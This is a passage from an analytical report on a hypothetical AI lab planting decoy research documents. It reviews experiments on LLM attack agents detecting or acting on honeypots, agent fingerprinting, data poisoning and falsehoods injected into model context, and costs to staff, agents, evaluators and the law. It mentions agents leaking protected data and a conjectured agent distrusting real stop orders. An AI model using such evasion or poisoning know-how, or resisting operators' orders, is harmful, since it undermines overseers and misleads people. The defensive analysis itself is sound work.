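By autumn 2026, researchers were testing attackers that expected deception. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, had three mid-sized open-weight models classify machines on 11 small networks. In half of the main runs, the models received guidance on the known signs of the honeypots in the test. With this guidance, recognition of honeypots rose from 19% to 97%, and the models mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

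The 19% average hides large differences between types of honeypot.

| What the honeypot imitated | Recognised without guidance | Recognised with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A remote login server | 68% | 98% |
| A web server | 38% | Over 99% |
| Industrial controllers and fuel-tank gauges | 1% | 96% |

Without help, the models did best on the kinds of system that their training data probably covered most thoroughly. Language models have extensive knowledge of machine-learning research, so a false training recipe may be closer to the first row than to the last.

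The 97% figure probably overstates how easily a reader would recognise a new decoy, because the test used standard open-source honeypots and the guidance was something like an answer key. A decoy recipe that Marlow writes once has no published list of telltale signs. But a thief who also stole Marlow's decoy generator would have something similar, so Marlow should test its decoys against readers who know how it made them.

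Attackers can also use suspicions they aren't certain of. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a limited budget and a pool of 12 real machines and eight honeypots. Their method ranks the machines partly by how genuine they look and abandons any that become too suspicious. They report that it allocated the budget effectively. Someone with 100 candidate recipes can do the same, because even a rough ranking lets them skip most of the tests.

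### Acting on a trap after noticing it

Spotting a decoy doesn't always stop an agent from using it. *Honeyquest for LLMs* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) used questionnaires to compare what models recognised with what they chose to do. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), that study found that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised.

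Roh and colleagues saw something similar in simulated attacks on web applications with known flaws. A defending model read each application's code and planned fake pages, hints and secrets. When a visitor touched one of these or attacked a place the model had predicted, software sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attackers were an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had already used in real intrusions.

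| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised without deception | With deception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (in 31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

These are large effects, but Marlow couldn't reproduce most of them with decoy documents. ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but only on the copy, and nobody can redirect a thief who has already taken the files. Roh and colleagues also didn't test whether blocking the same visitors would have worked as well.

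ARTEX's reports are more relevant to Marlow. In 30 of 110 valid runs with deception, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine, despite instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. It recorded a planted secret and questioned it in only seven runs. In five of the 30 runs, the same report called something else a decoy, so an agent that notices one false document in Marlow's folder may still trust the next.

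Claude Opus 4.8 submitted no planted secrets in 80 runs. That is a reason not to rely on attackers submitting them, but it doesn't show that better models are harder to fool, because the two attackers had different tools and instructions. Only Opus's instructions asked it to note any decoys it saw.

### Decoys beside an open door

Some defences look effective only because the defender also repaired a weakness. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) separated the effect of the defence from that of the repair, using a small language model and a mock service that leaked a real access key. Each set-up had 20 runs.

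| Set-up | Runs in which the agent took the protected records | Runs in which the defence cut the agent off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The real key leaks | 20 | 0 |
| The defender removes the leak | 0 | 0 |
| The defender puts a fake key where the leak was | 0 | 19 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft, so the fake key could only help detect attempts. In an earlier trial, a somewhat larger model ignored all the decoys and used the real key, which was easier to find. In a later trial, an agent with legitimate access also used a fake key, although its instructions contained the correct one.

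These models had only 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, and a stronger agent might explore more widely. But it still makes sense for Marlow to first remove clues such as the backup at 40%, and only then consider decoys to explain whatever clues remain.

Other results for decoys beside a real weakness vary widely. Roh and colleagues report that *AgentTrap* (2026), which puts fake web addresses next to a vulnerable one, reduced successful attacks from 95.8% to 79.2%. They also describe AgentSnare, which builds decoy machines during an attack and reported no real break-ins on 15 tasks. The tests were too different to show which design is better, but the 79.2% success rate against AgentTrap is a reason not to assume that agents will prefer the bait.

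Deception can also reveal who or what is reading. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that ask an agent to write something, such as a note explaining a change, before giving it what it wants. From the text and any name the agent gave, they identified which of 15 models was behind an attack with about 90% accuracy. The writing was still useful evidence when they told agents to give a false name. This method could help Marlow investigate an intruder on its own network, but not a thief reading files elsewhere.

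### From fake machines to false research claims

The security experiments help show how people and agents behave when they suspect deception. They are a much weaker guide to how many false recipes Marlow would need, because a reader checks a research claim differently.

| | Fake machine | False research claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How a reader checks it | Attacks it and sees how it responds | Compares it with other documents, then trains a model |
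| Where the check happens | On the defender's network | Often on the reader's own hardware |
| Time available | Minutes to a month in these experiments | Possibly many months |
| What it has to match | Mainly the behaviour of a real machine | Every related fragment, chart and published result |
| What an inconclusive check costs | Usually a few commands | Possibly a $2 million training run |

Most of these differences favour the reader. A false starting point for Lantern has to agree with the backup, the memory use and the progress chart, whereas fake servers can look quite different from one another. A thief can also test recipes without setting off an alarm, so the detection results apply only to insiders and agents that use Marlow's machines.

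A failed check can waste a reader's time, which helps Marlow. In the Tularosa experiment, people who hadn't been warned had plenty of innocent explanations for a failed attack. The group that faced decoys without a warning produced 3,015 failure messages for attacks through the Windows flaw, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these people kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. Someone whose copy of Lantern doesn't work might spend weeks looking for a bug in their own code.

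The traps that *AgentLSD* (2026) describes for testing AI security agents are closer to false research. Some fabricate evidence or push the agent towards a wrong hypothesis, and others make a decoy appear confirmed so that the agent stops too early. Marlow could adapt these to research, for example by planting a false explanation for the dip after 40% and a second document that seems to support it.

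None of these experiments tested whether anyone could recover a research technique from fragments, and neither did the experiments on fake documents. WE-FORGE's readers had to choose the real patent from a list, and AURA's cleaning tests counted the false facts that remained.

They also don't show how much help a reader would need. Decoys matter less if an AI agent can invent the secret without any fragments. An agent that needs fragments may still get better at choosing which candidates to test. If better choices halved the computing power it needed, the earlier ranked search of 100 recipes would cost $15,500 instead of $31,000. Marlow therefore shouldn't assume that a decoy that costs a thief $1,000 to test today will still cost that much next year.

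### A direct test of Marlow's decoys

Marlow can test whether a strong reader sees through the deception by hiring its own reconstructors. The test should use a technique that works but has never been published, ideally an older one whose disclosure would do Marlow little harm. The reconstructors must not have seen the technique before, which rules out any AI model trained on Marlow's internal documents.

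1. Marlow collects the fragments that a realistic thief, insider or agent could obtain, and writes decoys to go with them.
2. It assigns each reader at random to one of the groups in the table below. All readers get the same goal, time limit and computing budget.
3. Readers who don't get decoys receive genuine but irrelevant documents of the same length. Otherwise, decoys might seem to work merely because they add to the reading.
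4. Each reader submits code for one technique.
5. A separate team, which doesn't know the reader's group, trains new models with the submitted code. A reader succeeds if the code reaches the required quality with no more than half the usual computation.

| What the reader gets | No warning | Warning that some documents may be false | Explanation of how Marlow makes decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
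| The goal only | 39 runs | | |
| Real fragments and irrelevant documents | 39 runs | 39 runs | |
| Real fragments and decoys | 39 runs | 39 runs | 39 runs |

The four groups in the lower rows of the first two columns repeat the Tularosa design. The last column covers the kind of reader who did so well in the *Rouxii* experiment.

Marlow should count the working techniques that readers produce, because spotting decoys is a different skill. Merlin's red team found only about a quarter of the flaws and still built something workable. Marlow should also record the resources each reader uses before succeeding. If decoys double the average but every reader still succeeds, the success rate alone would not show the useful delay.

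The figure of 39 runs comes from a standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, where p̄ is their average:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If decoys cut the success rate from 50% to 20%, the formula gives 38.4, so each group needs 39 runs. Fisher's exact test is stricter and would require about 45 runs per group.

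| Success rate without decoys | Success rate with decoys | Runs needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 39 |
| 50% | 35% | 170 |
| 50% | 40% | 387 |
| 20% | 0% | 35 |

The last row is the difference Singer and colleagues observed with ten runs in each group. The table also shows why a small test can't establish that decoys are useless, because a test with 39 runs would usually miss a fall from 50% to 40%.

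The six groups need 234 runs. If each reader can spend up to $20,000 on candidate tests, the full design costs as much as $4.7 million. Using a technique whose value can be measured in $200 tests would cut this to about $470,000. Marlow could also begin with the two groups that get real fragments and no warning, which need only 78 runs. AI agents can do most of the reading, with a few outside experts to check whether people make different mistakes from the agents.

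The group that gets only the goal is easy to leave out, but the other results are hard to interpret without it. Suppose 10% of those readers succeed, compared with 50% of readers given real fragments and 20% of readers given fragments and decoys. The fragments add 40 percentage points and the decoys remove 30 of them, which is a very good result. If 45% succeed with only the goal, the technique was barely secret to begin with, and better decoys won't make it harder to work out from the goal alone.

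Decoys might even raise the success rate, because a false recipe can contain true parts. If Marlow suspects this, it can add a group that receives the decoys without the real fragments. If those readers do better than the ones who know only the goal, the decoys reveal part of the real recipe.

Testing a single technique shows only how well decoys protect that technique, so Marlow should spread the runs over several techniques and use each one in every group. Some should have parts that work separately, and others, like Lantern, parts that work only together. Marlow should also repeat a smaller version of the test whenever a much stronger model appears, because decoys that held success to 20% against last spring's models may not do so against the next ones.

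## What deception costs honest researchers, agents and evaluators

Any decoy good enough to mislead a thief can also mislead Marlow's engineers, agents and outside evaluators. A thief may read Marlow's files once, but the engineers and agents read them every day, and evaluators increasingly read them too. Marlow should therefore estimate the damage to their work before it plants any decoys.

### How many false items get through

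Suppose Marlow's search tools return 10,000 items a week to people and agents, and the store holds three decoys for each real item. If searches return decoys as readily as real items, 7,500 of the 10,000 are decoys. A keyed filter that misses 0.1% of them lets through 7.5 decoys a week, or 390 a year.

Honest readers get those 7.5 decoys along with 2,500 real items, so about 0.3% of what they read is false. Even at that rate, a project that draws on 200 items has a 45% chance of including at least one decoy. If 10,000 is instead the number of real items staff need each week, the tools have to retrieve 40,000 items in all, and 30 decoys get through.

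A sound cryptographic check almost never accepts a decoy by chance, so most decoys that get through will do so by routes that skip the filter. For example, an engineer might restore a folder from backup, somebody might export a table to a spreadsheet, or a new coding assistant might read the files directly. If ten of the week's 10,000 items arrive by such a route, an average of 7.5 will be false. The weekly total is the same as before, but one engineer gets nearly all the false items. This is easier to notice than scattered failures, though it spoils more of one person's work.

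The filter can also make the opposite mistake and hide real documents. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would hide 2.5 real documents a week, and nobody would get an error message showing that they exist.

A simple formula turns the misses into money:

weekly cost = R × d/(1 + d) × m × a × c.

R is the number of items retrieved, d the number of decoys per real item, m the filter's miss rate, a the share of false items that somebody acts on, and c the cost of each such mistake. If readers act on one in ten false items, and each mistake wastes a $2,000 training run and $2,000 of an engineer's time, the cost is $3,000 a week, or $156,000 a year. A thief who tests 100 candidate recipes in random order spends $101,000 on average, as a one-time cost. This comparison slightly overstates the relative cost of decoys, because one store of them may protect many secrets, but the thief can also reduce the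 cost to $31,000 by ranking the recipes first.

Marlow can estimate most of these numbers before it uses any real decoys.

1. List every route by which people and agents reach files, including backups, exports and agents' shared memory.
2. Plant harmless dummies, such as pages about an invented project, label them as decoys and count how many reach a reader. If searches match dummies 3,000 times and none gets through, Marlow can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%.
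3. Search everyone's notes for the invented project's name, to see how often people and agents copy what they read.
4. Check how many of the documents that people opened last month led to an experiment or a decision, and what those cost.
5. Add the costs that don't depend on the filter, such as maintenance, false alarms and looking after the key.

To let through only one false item a month, Marlow's filter would need a miss rate of about 0.003%. Marlow would need roughly 97,500 clean results to show that rate, and the tests would have to cover every route on the list.

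### One false page and what grows from it

For example, the better decoy page for Lantern states that large runs double the batch size 40% of the way through. An agent on another team could read the page in a restored backup, where there is no filter, and write "Large runs double the batch size at 40%" in its memory. Because the agent wrote this line itself, the line carries no label for the filter to check.

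Two weeks later a colleague asks the agent for Marlow's usual settings. She follows the note, loads harder text at the same point, and sees no improvement. Her report is honest and her measurements are correct, but she concludes that changing the training data partway through isn't worth pursuing, which is nearly the opposite of what the Lantern team knows. In the spring Marlow trains an internal assistant on its staff's notes and reports, and the assistant learns both the false setting and the mistaken conclusion.

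How far a falsehood spreads depends on how often readers repeat it. If each false document leads on average to r new ones, and r is below 1, a leaked decoy becomes an expected 1/(1 − r) false documents, including the decoy itself. That is two documents at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected number keeps growing for as long as people and agents keep copying. Agents probably raise r, because they write notes constantly and, as Ogundoyin and Ikram found, forward protected information during ordinary work.

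Deleting the original page does little to remove its claim, because the agent and the colleague have both restated it in their own words. Marlow also can't announce that the page was false without telling every insider, and any thief who later reads the announcement, which page to ignore. Even public corrections often fail. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited work after its retraction. Only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction.

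The training set is the worst place for a falsehood to end up. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation and found that the resulting model was more likely to repeat medical errors. Marlow's 0.3% is a much larger share, although attackers choose falsehoods that do harm, while most leaked decoys would concern obscure settings. Marlow could correct a falsehood with a little more training, much as Whiteout replaces true facts with false ones, but only if somebody knows it is there.

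The best precaution is to record sources. If each note in an agent's memory lists the documents behind it, Marlow can trace a leaked decoy to everything that relied on it and send corrections only to the people affected. It can also exclude notes with unverified sources from its training data. This takes storage and discipline, and it fails if somebody retypes a claim from memory.

### What a false statement does to a model's answer

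An agent might notice that a decoy it retrieves is wrong. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of tampering with a factual question on its way to a language model. They tried three kinds of tampering: an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, and an irrelevant fact. One example question asks who won a Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes. With a false sentence about Marie Curie in front of the question, the model answered "Marie Curie" instead of Barbara McClintock.

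The direct instruction to give wrong answers worked best, with a success rate of up to about 85%. That figure doesn't apply to Marlow, because a decoy recipe contains no such instruction. The false statement is more like a decoy, and it was less effective. However, the models had learned the right answers in training and could check the false statement against them. An agent at Marlow hasn't learned the results of a private experiment, so it has less reason to doubt a decoy that describes one.

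If an honest agent's tool skips the filter, the agent is in the same position as the thief's model in the AURA experiments, which got most film questions wrong. AURA picks the most damaging falsehoods, so a typical leaked decoy should do less harm. But decoys that score higher as a defence also do more damage when they reach a colleague.

Automatic detection helps less than its accuracy suggests. Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers on how uncertain the model seemed. The classifiers separated clean questions from tampered ones well when the kind of tampering was known in advance, but detecting tampering in general remained difficult. For Marlow, false items are also rare, so a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of true items would raise about 132 flags a week, of which only seven would be correct.

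### Honest people who set off alarms

Tripwires mislead nobody about the research, so their main drawback is false alarms. Liebowitz and colleagues argue that this drawback is minor. A systems administrator might open a fake server by accident during maintenance, but anyone who opens one is far more likely to be an intruder. They contrast tripwires with ordinary security software, which raises more alerts than anyone can investigate. The American retailer Target's software raised alarms at the start of the 2013 theft of 40 million card numbers from the company, but staff reportedly never followed them up.

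The argument holds for a file that nobody has any reason to open, but it is weaker where decoys sit among working documents. Ben Salem and Stolfo (2011) ran two user studies for *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* and described a trade-off between a decoy's usefulness and its interference with the owner's work. If an intruder can easily find a decoy, its owner may also open it by mistake.

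AI agents and automated tools make such mistakes more likely. The authorised agent that used a fake key in Ghifiardi's trial and the MiniMax software that opened customers' links were not trying to steal anything.

Suppose each of Marlow's 200 employees touches a tripwire by accident once in ten years, and one agent session in 10,000 does so. With 1,000 sessions a day, that makes about 57 false alarms a year, nearly two thirds of them from agents. If two real intruders a year also each set off an alarm, only about 3% of alarms are real. Investigating the false ones at two hours each takes 113 hours a year, which is reasonable for the chance to catch two intruders. The danger is that staff will stop investigating after dozens of false alarms from agents. An automatic response does more harm than an investigation, because cutting off an agent in the middle of a long training job may waste the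 whole run.

### Can Marlow keep decoys away from honest readers?

Defenders of decoys can reasonably answer most of these objections. Filters remove false items before anyone reads them, separate stores keep them out of ordinary searches, and tripwires can be placed where nobody works. A careful laboratory might therefore get the protection with almost none of the contamination.

Separation works well for tripwires but badly for chaff, because a thief can also use whatever keeps colleagues away from a decoy to identify it. In a collection of 100 real pages and 300 decoys, for example, other documents might link to each real page an average of four times and never link to a decoy. If the links fall at random, only about two real pages will have none. A thief who discards every unlinked page loses those two and removes all 300 decoys. Marlow could add links from real documents to the decoys,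 but then honest readers would follow them.

The keyed filter largely avoids this problem. It can hide decoys and the links to them from authorised readers, while a thief sees real and decoy pages that look equally well connected. Usage records may still reveal which pages are real, since authorised staff never open the decoys, so Marlow would have to keep those records somewhere else. The filter's weakness is that every new tool has to use it. AI laboratories adopt new tools constantly, and an engineer in a hurry will connect an agent to the raw files if the filtered ones load slowly.

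The defenders are therefore right about fake keys and servers, and about a filtered database that staff reach through a single program. Their case is much weaker for a research store that people copy, export and summarise every day.

### When a contradiction no longer means an error

Researchers find mistakes partly by noticing that two results disagree and working out why. When some results are planted, an engineer who can't reproduce a colleague's finding may assume it was a decoy and move on, leaving a real mistake uncorrected.

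A good filter keeps decoys rare enough that readers should still assume a false claim is an honest error. Suppose 2% of Marlow's real documents contain a serious honest error. Of the 2,500 real items that people read each week, 50 contain one, and people also read 7.5 decoys, so a false claim has only a 13% chance of coming from a decoy. Without the filter, they would read 7,500 decoys alongside the same 50 errors, and more than 99% of false claims would be deliberate. Readers would stop reporting them, and the 50 errors would go uncorrected.

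Planted failures can stop useful research without leaving a record. If a researcher in another team has independently thought of a penalty like Lantern's, she may read the false report that it damages large models and drop the idea. She might have found something better than Lantern. Marlow will never know, because its accounts list wasted runs but not the runs that people decided against.

Replication also gets harder when teams can't answer questions honestly. In most laboratories, an engineer puzzled by a result can ask the team that produced it. At Marlow, that team may have to keep up a cover story, and she could lose a week on an explanation its members know is wrong. Marlow should let them say that they can't discuss the result. That answer is unsatisfying, but she would know to look elsewhere.

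### The work of maintaining the lie, and the power of the key

The Merlin plans took the CIA and its laboratory seventeen months of technical work, but nobody had to update them every week. Marlow's decoys describe a project that keeps changing. If the Lantern team moves its backup from 40% to 35%, someone has to revise three decoy sets so that each coherently explains a backup at 35%. At two such changes a month and three hours per set, one secret takes 216 hours a year. Twenty secrets take 4,320 hours, more than two people's full-time work. A language model could draft the changes quickly, but someone who knows the real technique would still have to check them.

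Whoever controls the filter's key decides what the rest of Marlow can read. They can hide a real document from every authorised reader by labelling it a decoy, without a deletion that someone might notice. A manager could use this to hide an embarrassing test result, or a saboteur to hide a good one. Ordinary access controls allow some of the same abuse, but a reader who is refused access can usually see that something is there.

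Losing the key would be nearly as bad. Marlow would have 10,000 real documents mixed with 30,000 false ones that its own staff had designed to be convincing. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take almost four years of one person's work, and the checker would make mistakes. A sealed archive of the real documents would prevent this, but a thief who found the archive could ignore the chaff.

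Marlow can reduce these risks by splitting the key so that two people must agree to any change of label, and by keeping a permanent log that a third person reads. The third person should come from outside the teams whose work the labels affect. These arrangements make it harder for one person acting alone to abuse trust, but they don't remove the need to trust somebody.

### Evaluators who read the same files

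Outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access, because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, including some information about computing power and training. The six evaluators use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company's list of what they may see, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), includes source code, training data, technical documentation and conversations with researchers.

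A laboratory that used decoys could have false items in the material it shows evaluators. An evaluator who believed a decoy couldn't flag it, so the public would get a confident conclusion with no warning. Redactions are easier to handle because the evaluator can disclose them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can allow for the gaps.

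Evaluators want the same evidence that a laboratory has most reason to disguise. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers, and a technique like Lantern fits that description. An evaluator trying to judge how fast Marlow's research is advancing would need to know that Marlow had cut its training costs by two thirds, but the cover story about difficult text would hide that.

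Evaluators depend on true internal records, as a recent case shows. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public report with a private version and other unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version put the speed-up of Anthropic's research at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. From one indicator in the private report, METR calculated 1.97. METR could find this difference because Anthropic was more candid in the private version. If a planted figure had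 lowered the indicator by a tenth, METR would have calculated about 1.77 and had less reason to worry.

Evaluators are also easier to fool than a determined thief, because they have less time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit with access to a limited set of models and evaluations. Transluce can ask for more and will publicly report what OpenAI refused, but if it believed a decoy document was real, it would have no reason to ask for the original. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month visit by a team of six. A decoy that delays a well-funded competitor by half a year would outlast both visits.

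One of Apollo's terms offers some protection against cover stories. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Apollo can publish findings from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently, and it may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. The rule may well exist to protect the company, but it would also make a cover story harder to maintain, because someone would have to attest on OpenAI's behalf to a false account that an engineer may have repeated sincerely. This helps only if the person signing knows which accounts are false.

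Marlow should tell its evaluators that it uses decoys and either give them the filter or show them the register of false items. That adds perhaps six people to those who could betray the secret. If Marlow isn't willing to trust evaluators with the secret, a visible redaction is better than a decoy. Safety tests, incident reports and risk assessments should contain no planted falsehoods, to protect evaluators and any whistleblower who relies on these documents.

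### False records and the law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, forbids their developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the models' catastrophic risks or how the developers manage those risks (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Section 22757.15 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

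A false recipe in a locked folder is probably not a statement about catastrophic risk, but it becomes a problem if somebody uses it in one. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An employee who unknowingly copies a planted benchmark score into such a summary has acted in good faith. The company would have a harder time arguing that it acted reasonably, since it wrote the false score and left it where its own staff would find it. A court seems unlikely to be persuaded by that argument, although this is a reading of the law's text and not settled law.

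The same section lets a developer redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keeps the originals for five years. Marlow can therefore redact Lantern and has no legal need to invent a substitute.

European law is stricter about mistakes. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. A company remains fully responsible if its lawyers hand over something misleading. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Handing over a decoy by accident looks like clear negligence, since the company knew that its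 files contained decoys. The Commission must consider the gravity of the breach, so one stray page that Marlow corrected the next day would presumably lead to a much smaller fine.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The case isn't about decoys, but a company defending itself in such a case would want a judge to believe its internal records, and the other side would certainly ask how many were false.

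### Lying to one's own agents

Marlow's agents would meet more decoys than any person because they read more. Some developers have publicly discussed being honest with their models. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants to be honest with Claude, but weighs this against other needs, such as testing the model in artificial situations that would be dangerous to try for real. It also hopes for trusted communication in both directions.

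That exception doesn't fit research decoys very well. A test ends and its false statements can stay inside it, but an agent that reads a decoy in its working files carries the falsehood into real work, and nobody corrects it afterwards. With a working filter, Marlow deceives the thief but not its own agents. The conflict arises when Marlow deliberately gives an agent a cover story, perhaps because it worries that the agent will piece Lantern together.

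The constitution also makes it difficult to have Claude repeat a cover story. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to the people it deals with, though it may decline to share information. An agent trained this way should be willing to tell a colleague that it can't discuss Lantern, but it may well refuse to claim that Lantern is a project to save memory. If it makes that claim without knowing it is false, Marlow has made it mislead people.

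There is only indirect evidence on whether agents that expect planted falsehoods would stop believing true instructions. Apollo Research refers to earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour, so a model's suspicions about its situation can matter. In the Tularosa experiment, a warning led some people to blame their failures on decoys that weren't there. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, deceived some participants in one economics experiment and later invited everyone to another. The deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved.

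Some agents today may be too trusting rather than too suspicious. The attack program ARTEX, for example, sometimes treated one planted secret as real while calling something else a decoy. Years of decoys might still teach a more capable agent to doubt its operators. This is conjecture, but the harm could be serious, because such an agent might treat a real order to stop a faulty run as another trap.

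Marlow could guard against this by setting up one cryptographically signed channel in which it never deceives its agents. It would tell them that documents elsewhere may be false but signed instructions are not. The channel would cost little to run, and Marlow could use it to send corrections when a decoy has misled someone. It would be worth having only as long as nobody at Marlow used it to lie.

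### Who pays for each measure

The dollar figures in the table come from the Lantern examples and would change with Marlow's real costs.

| Measure | Cost to honest readers | Cost to the reconstructor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover story | Colleagues plan around a false purpose, and evaluators may repeat it | Small once other clues contradict it |
| Planted flawed recipe | A wasted run and about two days' work, or $4,000, each time someone acts on it | Between a saving of $53,000 and an extra $37,000, depending on how much of it is false |
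| Planted false failure | Researchers drop sound ideas, and nobody can count the loss | Up to $2 million per run if only large models can disprove it |
| Chaff without a filter | Three out of four documents are false, and people stop correcting real errors | About $1,000 for each equally believable decoy |
| Chaff with a keyed filter | About $156,000 a year, plus the risk of losing or abusing the key | The same for an outsider, but nothing for an insider or agent who reads through the filter |
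| Chaff in a separate store | Almost nothing | Almost nothing if links show which store staff use |
| Marked copies | Nothing for marks in layout or wording, but spoilt runs if the marks are false claims | No extra testing, but a risk of exposure unless the leaker rewrites the text |
| Noise | Small counts and small improvements become unreadable | High for details of a single run, low for a pattern across hundreds |
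| Tripwires | About 57 false alarms and 113 hours of checking a year | A risk of being caught on Marlow's machines, and nothing elsewhere |
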